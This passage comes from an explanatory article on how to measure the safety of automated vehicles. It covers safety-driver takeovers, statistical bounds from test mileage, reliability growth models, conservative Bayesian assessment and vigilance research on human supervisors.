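Outsiders can't sort California's takeovers the way the Munich team sorted its own. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analyzed the 2022 and 2023 filings for the US Department of Transportation. Human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements, some of them as a precaution. But only 4% of the reports had distinct descriptions of what happened, so outsiders can't work out how many of the disengagements were precautionary.

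False negatives are harder to study because takeover logs don't record them. If a test car rolls through a stop sign while the driver is looking elsewhere and nobody is crossing, there is no disengagement and no crash. This event isn't part of f, since it would not have caused a crash, but the same mistake at a busy junction might cause one.

So f depends on the traffic as well as the software. If a car runs a stop sign once in 1,000 miles and somebody is in its way one time in 50, those mistakes contribute one hazardous failure every 50,000 miles. On streets where somebody is in the way one time in five, the same mistakes would contribute one every 5,000 miles. A company that tests on quiet streets and records only crashes and takeovers could miss most of these mistakes.

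Koopman (2020), in *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)*, calls disengagements "exactly the wrong metric" for the safety of road testing. The risk to other people comes from drivers failing to take over when they should, and a disengagement count omits those failures.

### Where the model is too simple

The model uses a single miss rate for a whole fleet, but some failures are much easier to catch than others. A driver has several seconds to notice that the car is creeping toward a parked truck, but almost no time to react if the steering fails during a turn.

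Suppose the software makes 90 slow errors in a million miles, of which the driver misses 1%, and 10 sudden errors, of which the driver misses 30%. That produces about 3.9 crashes and an overall miss rate of 3.9%. If the engineers then fix every slow error, the hazardous failure rate falls by 90%, but crashes fall only to 3, and the miss rate rises to 30% even though the driver is as alert as before. Anyone who assumed the old miss rate still applied would have expected 0.39 crashes.

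Zhao and colleagues make the general point that a backup's chance of success depends on the mix of problems it faces, which changes with each software update. The driver's alertness also changes, since people watch less closely when a machine seldom fails. Koopman and Osyk argue that a safety driver's job can therefore become harder as the software improves. So a company can't simply multiply the s it measured last year by this year's f.

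Takeovers can also cause crashes. A startled driver may brake too hard, or swerve into the next lane without knowing whether it is clear. If t is the chance that a takeover causes a crash, the supervised crash rate becomes f × s plus the disengagement rate times t. Car D's drivers took over 100 times in a million miles. If one takeover in 200 caused a crash, that would add an average of half a crash to the one they failed to prevent. These crashes would not happen without a safety driver, so the supervised record can exaggerate the software's faults as well as hide them. The caution that Templeton recommends increases the risk of such crashes, but that risk is probably worth taking while the software still makes frequent mistakes.

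The model also leaves out severity, so a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian each count as one crash. A better version would calculate f × s for each kind of failure, multiply each result by the average harm, and add them up. In the Munich test, takeovers happened disproportionately at low speeds, near stationary objects and traffic lights, although the route included a stretch of highway where the van typically drove at 80 to 100 kilometers per hour. A total made up mostly of such takeovers tells us little about a rare highway failure that could kill somebody. For this reason, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* recommends grading outcomes by severity and tracking harsh braking, unsafe gaps and maneuvers that force other road users to react, as well as collisions.

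These complications add unknowns to an equation that already had too many, so none of them makes f easier to recover from a supervised record.

### Measuring interventions better

Some proposed metrics add context to each takeover. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) tested their metrics on an electric cart that delivered mail around the University of California, San Diego, in the summer and fall of 2019. A logging device recorded every switch between automated and manual driving, along with the cart's position and speed. The researchers could then calculate how far and how long the cart drove itself between interventions, and how far and how long the safety driver drove during each one.

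In 89.9 kilometers of automated driving, the cart averaged 380 meters, or 106 seconds, between interventions. The driver then drove for an average of 23 meters, or 12 seconds, and so was in control for about a tenth of the time. The researchers say these manual-driving figures account for "safety driver dependability," by which they mean how much the cart depended on its driver. The figures don't measure how dependable the driver was.

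The researchers also divided each trip by type of road and mapped where the interventions happened. One delivery route ran mostly along ordinary roads. More than half of the other was on alleys and walkways without marked lanes, where the cart had to deal directly with pedestrians. A single average would conceal that difference. (The map itself has a weakness, because it scales each spot's count to the highest count on the map and not to the number of times the cart drove past, so a stretch that the cart used often will look worse.)

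The distance between interventions fell from 414 meters in summer to 283 in fall. The same driver made every intervention, so a switch to a more cautious driver can't explain the drop. Paz and colleagues attribute it to students returning to campus and filling the routes, which is plausible, though software changes could also have contributed. In their figures, a needless intervention counts the same as one that prevented a collision, and dangers the driver overlooked don't appear.

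To estimate f, a company would need data on the missed failures and on which takeovers were necessary. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, gives the analogy of a car with two redundant computers. If one crashes every ten minutes, the other keeps the car going and nobody notices a problem for a day. But if the designers assumed one crash a year, both computers will fail together far sooner than they expected. He therefore recommends counting the failures that a backup conceals and checking how often the backup works. If designers assume that 99% of recoveries succeed but only 90% do, ten times as many failures get through as they planned for.

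Koopman also suggests a way to find errors that nobody noticed at the time. A car that has three types of sensor and acts on the majority result can record each time one sensor disagrees with the other two. A developer could similarly search the driving logs for near misses and traffic violations, including those in which the safety driver did not intervene.

Searching the logs for the software's dangerous mistakes, without regard to what the drivers did, could provide an estimate of the share that drivers miss. Suppose drivers corrected 90 dangerous mistakes in a million miles, and the search finds 50, of which the drivers had corrected 45. The drivers apparently miss about 10%, so their 90 corrections imply about 100 dangerous mistakes in total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two overlapping samples.

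The estimate depends on the assumption that the drivers and the search overlook different mistakes. If both tend to miss pedestrians in dark clothing at night, the true total is higher than 100. The estimate may also be too high, because a prompt takeover can cut a mistake short before it appears in the log, which makes the drivers look less reliable than they are. The company would still have to estimate how many of the 100 mistakes would have ended in a crash, usually by replaying them in simulation.

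Staging failures on a test track measures s more directly but probably gives too favorable a figure. Koopman points out that a driver can pay attention on the day of a test and still struggle to do so through six months of shifts in which almost nothing happens. He would also measure attention throughout real shifts, and check whether a driver who swerved into another lane knew it was clear or just got lucky.

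Researchers can also estimate the software's failure rate without a safety driver. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from the company Comma AI, in simulated traffic. Openpilot failed in roughly one of every 10,000 simulations. Each lasted 10 seconds at about 20 meters per second, so the rate was roughly one failure every 1,250 miles. With strong caveats, the paper compared this result with disengagement rates, the only real-world figures available. Comma AI had claimed one disengagement per hour in 2018, or about one every 45 miles at the simulated speed.

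Disengagements were about 28 times as frequent as simulated failures. If both numbers described the same software on the same roads, about 96% of the disengagements would have been unnecessary to prevent a failure. But real roads may have been harder than the simulated ones, and the simulator may have left out some hazards that made people take over.

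## What test miles and falling disengagement rates can prove

When a car has no safety driver, its crashes directly measure the hazardous failure rate. But serious failures are rare, so a good record over a few million miles can easily be luck.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose that an ADS has the same small probability F of a failure, such as a fatal crash, in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives one mile without failing is 1 − F. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF). The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean run drops to 5%:

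e^(−nF) = 0.05, so nF = ln 20 ≈ 3, and F ≈ 3/n

After a million miles without a failure, for example, one can be 95% confident that the car fails less than three times per million miles. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*, derive the same rule and show that 99.99% confidence would raise the 3 to about 9. The 95% confidence means that a car with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safe, which also depends on what one believed before the test.

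The best-known use of this calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which an ADS would have to drive without a single death to show that it is at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years. The report makes the same calculation for injuries and crashes, and for two harder tasks:

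| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

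The 275 million miles in the first row is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. Smaller differences from human performance are harder to detect, and detecting that a car is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

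Two aerospace papers had reached much the same conclusion about highly reliable software almost a quarter of a century before the 2016 RAND report. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that the report ignores them.

The California DMV counted more than 9 million test miles in the last reporting year. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 30 years, even with the miles of many companies' cars, running different software, counted together.

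Miles with a safety driver can't by themselves bound the rate of driverless failures, because the driver catches some of the failures. If the software fails f times per mile and the driver misses a share s of those failures, a clean record over n supervised miles bounds only f × s, so the bound on f is 3/(n × s). The California DMV listed 3.9 million supervised miles for the year to November 2024. If nobody had died in those miles and drivers missed 1% of the potentially fatal failures, the record would still be compatible with software that would cause a fatal crash every 13,000 miles without a driver. The 1% is a guess, since the companies don't know s.

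Even if that year's 552,895 driverless miles had included no crashes of any kind, the bound would have been one crash every 184,000 miles. That isn't enough to show that the cars matched Templeton's ordinary driver, who has one police-reported accident every 500,000 miles. California requires 50,000 supervised miles before driverless testing. Even if a company could drive that distance without a safety driver and without a crash, it would have shown only that its cars crash less than once every 17,000 miles.

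A company can't collect the miles that would count as evidence of driverless safety until it has removed the safety driver. Waymo's commercial robotaxis have since covered driverless miles much faster than RAND's hypothetical fleet, but Waymo had to decide the cars were safe enough before it had that record.

The calculation also assumes that each mile is an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor's doubt about this assumption eventually undermines the confidence that clean miles provide, whereas confidence can keep growing if the record includes some failures. This is probably because a long clean run also fits a car whose successes come in streaks, in which case a million miles amount to far fewer than a million independent trials. Failures scattered through the record make streaks less plausible.

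A more practical difficulty is that companies keep changing the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Under a strict reading, every update resets the count of test miles to zero.

### Extrapolating a falling disengagement rate

Disengagements are common enough to show a trend within months, even while the software is changing. Engineers have long used software reliability growth models to extrapolate such trends. These models assume that a program contains many faults, each causing occasional failures. After a failure, engineers try to fix the fault behind it, so failures become rarer. Analysts fit a model to the distances between past failures to forecast the distance to the next one.

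In one standard version, the Musa-Okumoto model, the failure rate at time t is

λ / (1 + λθt)

where λ is the starting rate and θ sets how quickly it falls. If the rate takes one year to halve, it takes two more years to halve again, because testing tends to expose the most troublesome faults first. If θ is zero, the rate never falls.

Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to Waymo's California filings in an earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The filings covered 51 months and 528 disengagements but gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's miles. They repeated this to see how much the placement affected the results.

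After each disengagement, the models forecast the median distance to the next one. They disagreed, and most turned out to be consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers could measure this because the forecasts came with probabilities. When a model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within a certain distance, it should come within that distance about 30% of the time. The researchers then used each model's past errors to correct its later forecasts, which removed most of the bias and brought the models closer together. Their best estimate at the end of the period was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. (For events that occur at random at a steady rate, the average distance is about 1.4 times the median, so this corresponds to roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles per disengagement.)

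Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied four companies from December 2017 to November 2019, a period when the filings gave the date of each disengagement. They adjusted for each car's monthly mileage and fitted three growth models, plus a more flexible curve that could follow uneven progress. The rates below come from each company's best-fitting growth model.

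| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles at the start | Rate at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cruise | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 190,871 | 43 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Zoox | 97,780 | 58 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No single model fitted all four developers best. For Zoox, the Musa-Okumoto model fitted best with θ at zero, meaning no improvement in two years. The hundredfold improvement at Pony AI, a robotaxi developer, is much less reliable than it looks because its starting rate is very uncertain. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day.

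Hong and colleagues interpret a falling disengagement rate as improvement in the technology. Better technology probably explains part of the fall, but their data didn't include driving speed, test environment or vehicle model, and a change in any of these could also affect the rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general problem with data that companies file to satisfy a rule, and sets out conditions such data should meet before anyone uses them for comparisons.

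Several of these trends did not continue in later filings. Waymo's disengagement rate rose sharply in 2021, when it introduced a new vehicle. Zoox's rate was flat at one disengagement every 1,700 miles in its first two years, but by Consumer Watchdog's tally it averaged one every 60,682 miles in 2025. A forecast based on those first two years would have been wrong by a factor of 36.

### Why a trend can't vouch for the latest update

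Zhao and colleagues still recommend growth models for planning road tests. A company has plenty of data to fit a model that forecasts how many disengagements its engineers will have to review next quarter. A wrong forecast does little harm, and the company soon discovers the error.

They don't accept the same forecasts as evidence of safety. Part of their objection is that the count includes needless takeovers and misses dangers nobody noticed. But even a perfect count of hazardous failures wouldn't be enough, because a trend shows the combined effect of many updates, and a generally falling trend can include some that made the car worse. The safety of the cars on the road today depends on the latest update. The model assumes that this update continued the trend, and nothing in the data contradicts its forecast until the next failure comes surprisingly early.

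It can take a long time to notice that an update has made a rare failure more common. Suppose an update raises the rate of fatal crashes tenfold, from one per 100 million miles to one per 10 million. A fleet that drives 9 million miles a year would take more than a year, on average, to have its first fatal crash. If an update instead raised the disengagement rate tenfold, from one every 10,000 miles to one every 1,000, the same fleet would have about 25 disengagements a day instead of two or three, and its engineers would notice the same day.

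For the method to work, a company would need a sound argument that every update makes hazardous failures rarer. Zhao and colleagues describe such an argument as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible." Testing each release in simulation, rerunning a growing library of past failures, and restricting how the software learns might all help support such an argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that, for now, each version needs some road testing of its own.

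### Starting from a prior belief

A company that can't drive far enough to prove its case needs other evidence. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use that evidence to form a prior belief about the failure rate, then update it with the test results. Normally the assessor has to specify how likely every possible failure rate is. Few engineers could justify that much detail, and when the test produces few or no failures, the made-up details can largely determine the answer.

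The conservative Bayesian inference of Zhao and colleagues requires much less from the assessor, who states how confident they are that the car meets its engineering target and sets a failure rate below which no car could go, since tires can burst however good the software is. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits those statements and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Anyone who accepts the statements and the model of the test should be at least that confident.

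In the paper's example, a company aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with about one death per 9 billion miles. Before any road testing, it is 90% confident that it has succeeded. It wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The worst-case prior puts the 90% exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the human rate. (Testing would soon expose a car that was much worse than that, so it is the barely inadequate car that is hardest to rule out.)

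The odds therefore start at 9 to 1 in the company's favor, and it needs 19 to 1. A car that meets the target would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, while a car at the human rate would have a 47% chance of doing so. That record is about 2.1 times as likely from a car that meets the target, which is just enough to raise the odds to 19 to 1. The company needs 69 million miles without a death instead of RAND's 275 million.

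Starting with only 10% confidence would have required 476 million miles, and starting with 50% would have required about 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure. The reduction in required miles comes entirely from starting with 90% confidence, so the argument is only as good as the reasons for that confidence.

Those reasons can't come from road miles. By the classical calculation, 90% confidence in the company's target would take about 21 billion clean miles, and a company that had driven them wouldn't need the method. The company also can't use the same miles both to justify the prior and to update it, since that would count them twice. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing on simulation, the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and above all a separate safety subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional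 methods. In 2019 they wrote that justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars was an unsolved problem.

A backup also helps less if it tends to fail at the same moments as the main system. Suppose two perception systems each miss a hazard once in 10,000 kilometers. If their errors are independent, both miss it together once in 100 million kilometers, and engineers can establish that by testing each one over tens of thousands of kilometers. But when Gottschalk and colleagues tested neural networks that recognize images, the errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.6. With that correlation, the two systems would fail together about once every 17,000 kilometers, so the second would add very little. The experiments used small academic datasets, so the figure may not apply to cars, but a company that relies on a backup should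 have to show that the backup's errors are independent of the main system's.

The method also has drawbacks for the company. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the cars are safer than the target, because the prior gives no reason to believe it. A death during testing greatly increases the mileage required. After one death, the company would need 3.9 billion miles to support a death rate about 60% below the human one, even with its 90% prior. A standard Bayesian analysis that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand would require 1.15 billion.

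### Carrying miles over to a new version

The same approach offers a compromise between discarding old miles after an update and counting them in full. The assessor adds a second belief, about how likely it is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues work through the case in which the old version has already driven its 69 million clean miles:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
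| --- | --- |
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt means 19 million miles of testing. The figure in the last row is higher than the 69 million miles a company needed when starting from scratch, because that first assessment began with 90% confidence that the old version met its target. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. A company with direct grounds for 90% confidence in the new version would do better to start the assessment from scratch.

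In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the idea to changes in driving conditions. Their example is a car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. For a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 traffic scenarios, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving helps less and less because it can't settle whether the two seasons are comparable. The paper leaves software updates, probably the more pressing case for a developer, to future work.

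In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, the resulting safety claims can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to make cautious assumptions. California's filings contain vague descriptions, so safety claims based on them could have the same problem. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for reducing the mileage that carmakers need for validation. Several looked promising, but all had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

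A company could put cars on the road before the evidence is complete, but only a few at a time. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues, called "confidence bootstrapping," for deploying in stages. At each stage, the company calculates a conservative probability that the fleet will get through the next stretch of driving without an accident, which is easier to support than a claim about the car's lifetime failure rate. The company then uses the accident-free miles from one stage to justify a larger next one. Fewer people are exposed to the risk while there is little evidence, but the company still needs a well-founded prior before it deploys the first car.

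## Why people miss failures of automation that seldom fails

Any estimate based on supervised miles depends on the miss rate, s, which depends on whether a person notices something rare after hours without a problem. Psychologists began studying this during the Second World War, when British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. The airmen were well trained and motivated, but according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

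### Watching for rare events

In Mackworth's clock test, as Noyes describes it, people watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other watching tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

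Mackworth also looked for remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce the decline or even eliminate it. Urging people to pay closer attention had no effect. (Amphetamines also helped for a while, a remedy that no testing program is likely to adopt.)

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare signals. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, stop looking, or see the signal but want more evidence before reporting it. In a 1969 experiment, people watched a row of six disks that appeared every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The more often a larger disk appeared, the more willing they were to report one, rightly or wrongly. So someone who rarely sees a real signal may doubt the next one. A safety driver with this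 problem would make fewer needless takeovers but also miss more real dangers.

A machine's good record also leads to a related problem, automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found that it occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. They trust the machine to manage and turn their attention to the other tasks. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. A safety driver who isn't allowed to use a phone has fewer distractions than most people, but entering a note about the car's last mistake is also a competing task.

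*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job. The operator also has to watch for those conditions, and Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't do this for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A 2020 blog post about the paper, also titled *Ironies of automation*, recommends considering this before relying on a human to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

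Bainbridge also explained why taking over is difficult even for someone who notices the problem. Operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. An operator who has to act suddenly lacks that knowledge and must decide with very little information. A safety driver whose mind has wandered is in the same position and has perhaps two seconds to catch up.

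### Experiments with drivers

One experiment on a Swedish test track fairly closely resembled a safety driver's situation. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018) recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or helped develop automated driving. Each supervised an SUV that followed a lead car at up to 70 kilometers per hour and drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the lead car swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car, about three seconds before the SUV would reach it.

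The first 30 people received only brief instructions, and their SUV braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time. The longest glance was by a person who looked at the center of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another participant was asleep when the SUV reached the obstacle.

For the other 76 people, the SUV did not brake. They received warnings whenever they looked away for too long, and 60 of them had taken a class explaining that the car would not detect objects on the road. The warnings increased the time drivers spent looking at the road, to 93% shortly before the obstacle appeared, compared with 76% in the first group. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. Thirty of the drivers also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of them crashed, and seven of those nine had their hands on the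 wheel beforehand.

Most of those who crashed said that they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle or had realized too late that it wouldn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, while those who avoided the obstacle rated it at 3.8. The researchers asked about trust afterwards, so some people may have rated it highly to explain their crash to themselves. Looking away also mattered more than the paper's emphasis on "eyes on threat" suggests. In the last experiment, six of the 16 people who crashed had glanced away shortly before, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash.

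The 28% figure has a 95% range of about 19% to 39%. It may overstate the danger, since there was no other traffic and some participants said hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have hurt them. But a person can look straight at a hazard and still wait for the car to act.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested for the vigilance decrement by having participants supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards. Detection fell steeply during the drive, and reactions slowed. Participants also found the work demanding and stressful, although they only had to watch.

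A follow-up with 60 drivers, mostly young students, tested whether boredom or overload makes drivers worse at noticing hazards over time. In a simulator, they traveled at 60 miles per hour through fog, passing cars stopped at intersections every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 15 inches into the lane, and participants pressed a button when they saw one. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that drivers' ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21% over 40 minutes. They did worse when cars came more often or appeared on an unpredictable side of the road, which suggests overload. False alarms also fell during the drive, which is consistent with people becoming more reluctant to press the button.

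The simulation was much harder than driving in that each stopped car was visible for only a third of a second. It was easier in that a dangerous one appeared every 38 or 75 seconds on average, whereas a safety driver may wait weeks for a serious failure. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a safety driver would miss. The speed of the decline in detection is more worrying, because most of it had happened by the second ten-minute period. DeLucia, quoted in Rice University's *Warning* (2019), concluded that the well-known difficulty of monitoring over long periods extends to automated cars.

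Other studies measure how quickly people respond to hazards. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator experiment, drivers braked or steered later when supervising the car than when driving it, and had less time left before a collision. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had participants do visual tasks of various lengths, then look at a road scene and press a button if it contained a hazard. The results were more reassuring, as looking away for longer made participants neither slower nor less accurate.

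These results are compatible if seeing a hazard is quick and deciding to intervene is slow. Glaser's participants only had to recognize danger. A supervising driver also has to judge whether the car is about to deal with it, and Victor's drivers often judged wrongly. The response times of less than a second in California's early filings don't include this judgment.

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 ordinary drivers in a simulated Level 3 car for *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*. The drivers looked at the car's tablet display more when the car was driving than when they were. But the time they spent looking through the windshield didn't differ significantly between the two modes, and it didn't decline significantly during the drive. In an earlier study that Cai and colleagues cite, 41% of drivers' gaze was on the road during automated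 driving, compared with 75% during manual driving.

The studies may disagree because the earlier one involved tasks unrelated to driving, whereas Cai and colleagues gave their drivers nothing else to do, as a company would with its safety drivers. That explanation would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency. But Cai and colleagues also grouped together everything visible through the windshield, including the landscape on either side, so a driver looking at a field would have seemed attentive. And the car told drivers when to take over, so they didn't have to notice a failure without a warning.

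In the study closest to real test driving, *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023), seven people acted as safety drivers for a total of 25 laps of a route on Sydney streets. At a busy T-junction, an infrared camera recorded where each person's head was pointing, and software compared this with the positions of the pedestrians and vehicles the car had detected. The software classed attention as regular on 15 laps and low on 10.

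All seven drivers were attentive on their first lap, but only two remained so on every lap. If attention were unrelated to lap number, the chance that none of the ten low-attention laps would be a first lap would be about one in 75. The researchers think the drivers became more confident in the vehicle. The drivers may also have learned the junction and needed to look around less. The camera couldn't track their eyes, so a driver who glanced sideways without turning their head might have seemed inattentive.

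None of these experiments tested professional safety drivers on ordinary shifts. Victor's participants were carmaker employees with other jobs, the Sydney group was playing a role, and the simulator studies used students or other ordinary drivers. Professionals know that they are in a prototype and that their job is to find its mistakes, so they probably trust it less, but they also spend many more hours watching it work.

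### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk argue that the miss rate depends on how often the software fails. They describe five regions, which a prototype passes through as it improves:

1. The software makes dangerous mistakes every few seconds. Nobody should test it on a public road.
2. It fails fairly often but works most of the time. The driver expects another failure soon and stays alert, so the main risks are a clumsy response and, eventually, fatigue.
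3. It fails infrequently. The driver may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to be dangerous.
4. It fails very infrequently and usually detects its own failures in time to warn the driver. Even a rather inattentive driver may be good enough.
5. It essentially never fails, and the driver is there in case that belief is wrong.

They call the third region the "valley of degraded supervision." In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton similarly suggested a "valley of danger." He pointed out that drivers have to adjust conventional cruise control every few miles, which keeps them alert, so a better system could be more dangerous.

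A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. The crash rate with a safety driver is about f × s, where f is the hazardous failure rate. Suppose a company's software and drivers go through these stages:

| Hypothetical | Early software | Improved software | Mature software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous failure rate (f) | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000,000 miles |
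| Miss rate (s) | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| Crashes with a safety driver | 1 in 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 500,000 miles | 1 in 5,000,000 miles |
| How often one driver faces a hazardous failure | Every two weeks | Every five months | Every 40 years |

The last row assumes 100 automated miles per shift and 250 shifts a year. Between the first and second stages, the software's failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was, but the crash rate doubles because drivers become 20 times more likely to miss a failure. By the third stage, the software has improved enough to outweigh the drivers' inattention.

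The valley exists only if the miss rate rises faster than the failure rate falls. If drivers missed 0.5% of failures at the second stage, the fleet would crash once every 2 million miles, half as often as before. Koopman and Osyk drew their curves from hypothetical data to illustrate one scenario with better supervision and one with worse. In the worse one, the test vehicle is more dangerous over part of the curve than a conventional car with a human driver. The laboratory research makes it plausible that the miss rate rises as failures become rarer, but nobody has published a curve for safety drivers.

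To draw one, a company would need to know s, the share of hazardous failures that its drivers missed, at several stages of development. By the same 3/n rule that applies to clean miles, about 3,000 hazardous failures without a miss would show with 95% confidence that s is below 0.1%. Early software would produce that many in 3 million miles, so measuring s would be feasible at that stage. The mature software would produce about three over the same distance, far too few to measure s.

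An experiment on a closed track could fill the gap. Researchers would assign professional safety drivers at random to cars that fail at different rates, let them get used to the car over many shifts, and then stage a single dangerous fault. To measure a miss rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, they would need roughly 750 drivers at each failure rate. They couldn't save money by staging dozens of faults for each driver, because failures would then no longer be rare.

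Koopman and Osyk warn against relaxing supervision as the software matures. They expect drivers to need more training and closer monitoring when it moves from immature to moderately good. That seems sensible even without proof that supervision gets worse at this stage, since unnecessary precautions would waste some money, but leaving out necessary ones could kill somebody.

### Keeping the driver alert

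The oldest countermeasure is a second person in the car, who may notice what the driver misses. If the driver misses 2% of hazardous failures and the colleague catches half of those in time, the miss rate falls to 1%. It could fall much further if both people watched the road and their lapses were independent. But the colleague mostly watches a screen, has to shout a warning before the driver can act, and may become bored on the same quiet road. Companies haven't published miss rates for crews of one and two, so the size of the benefit is unknown. (Uber had stopped using a second operator by the time of the Tempe crash.)

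Shift limits have better experimental support, but the AVSC's suggested break every two hours doesn't match the experiments, in which most of the decline in vigilance comes in the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of reactions. Frequent short breaks might do more good than a long one every two hours. A two-person crew could manage this by swapping who watches the road, though only the person in the driver's seat could take over quickly. City driving is less monotonous than a clock test, so the decline may be slower on the road.

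Camera monitoring keeps people's eyes on the road. In Victor's first experiment, which had no warnings, a third of participants looked away for more than 8 seconds at least once. None did in the second, where a researcher in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and triggered warnings. More than a quarter of the drivers who received warnings still crashed, so a camera can't ensure that a driver will act. But it can detect a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone and so has almost no chance of catching a sudden failure.

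The Sydney system goes a little further by checking whether the driver looked at particular pedestrians and vehicles. It is intended for warnings, but it can only compare the direction of the driver's head with the positions of objects the car has detected. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the system can't flag that the driver didn't look at them.

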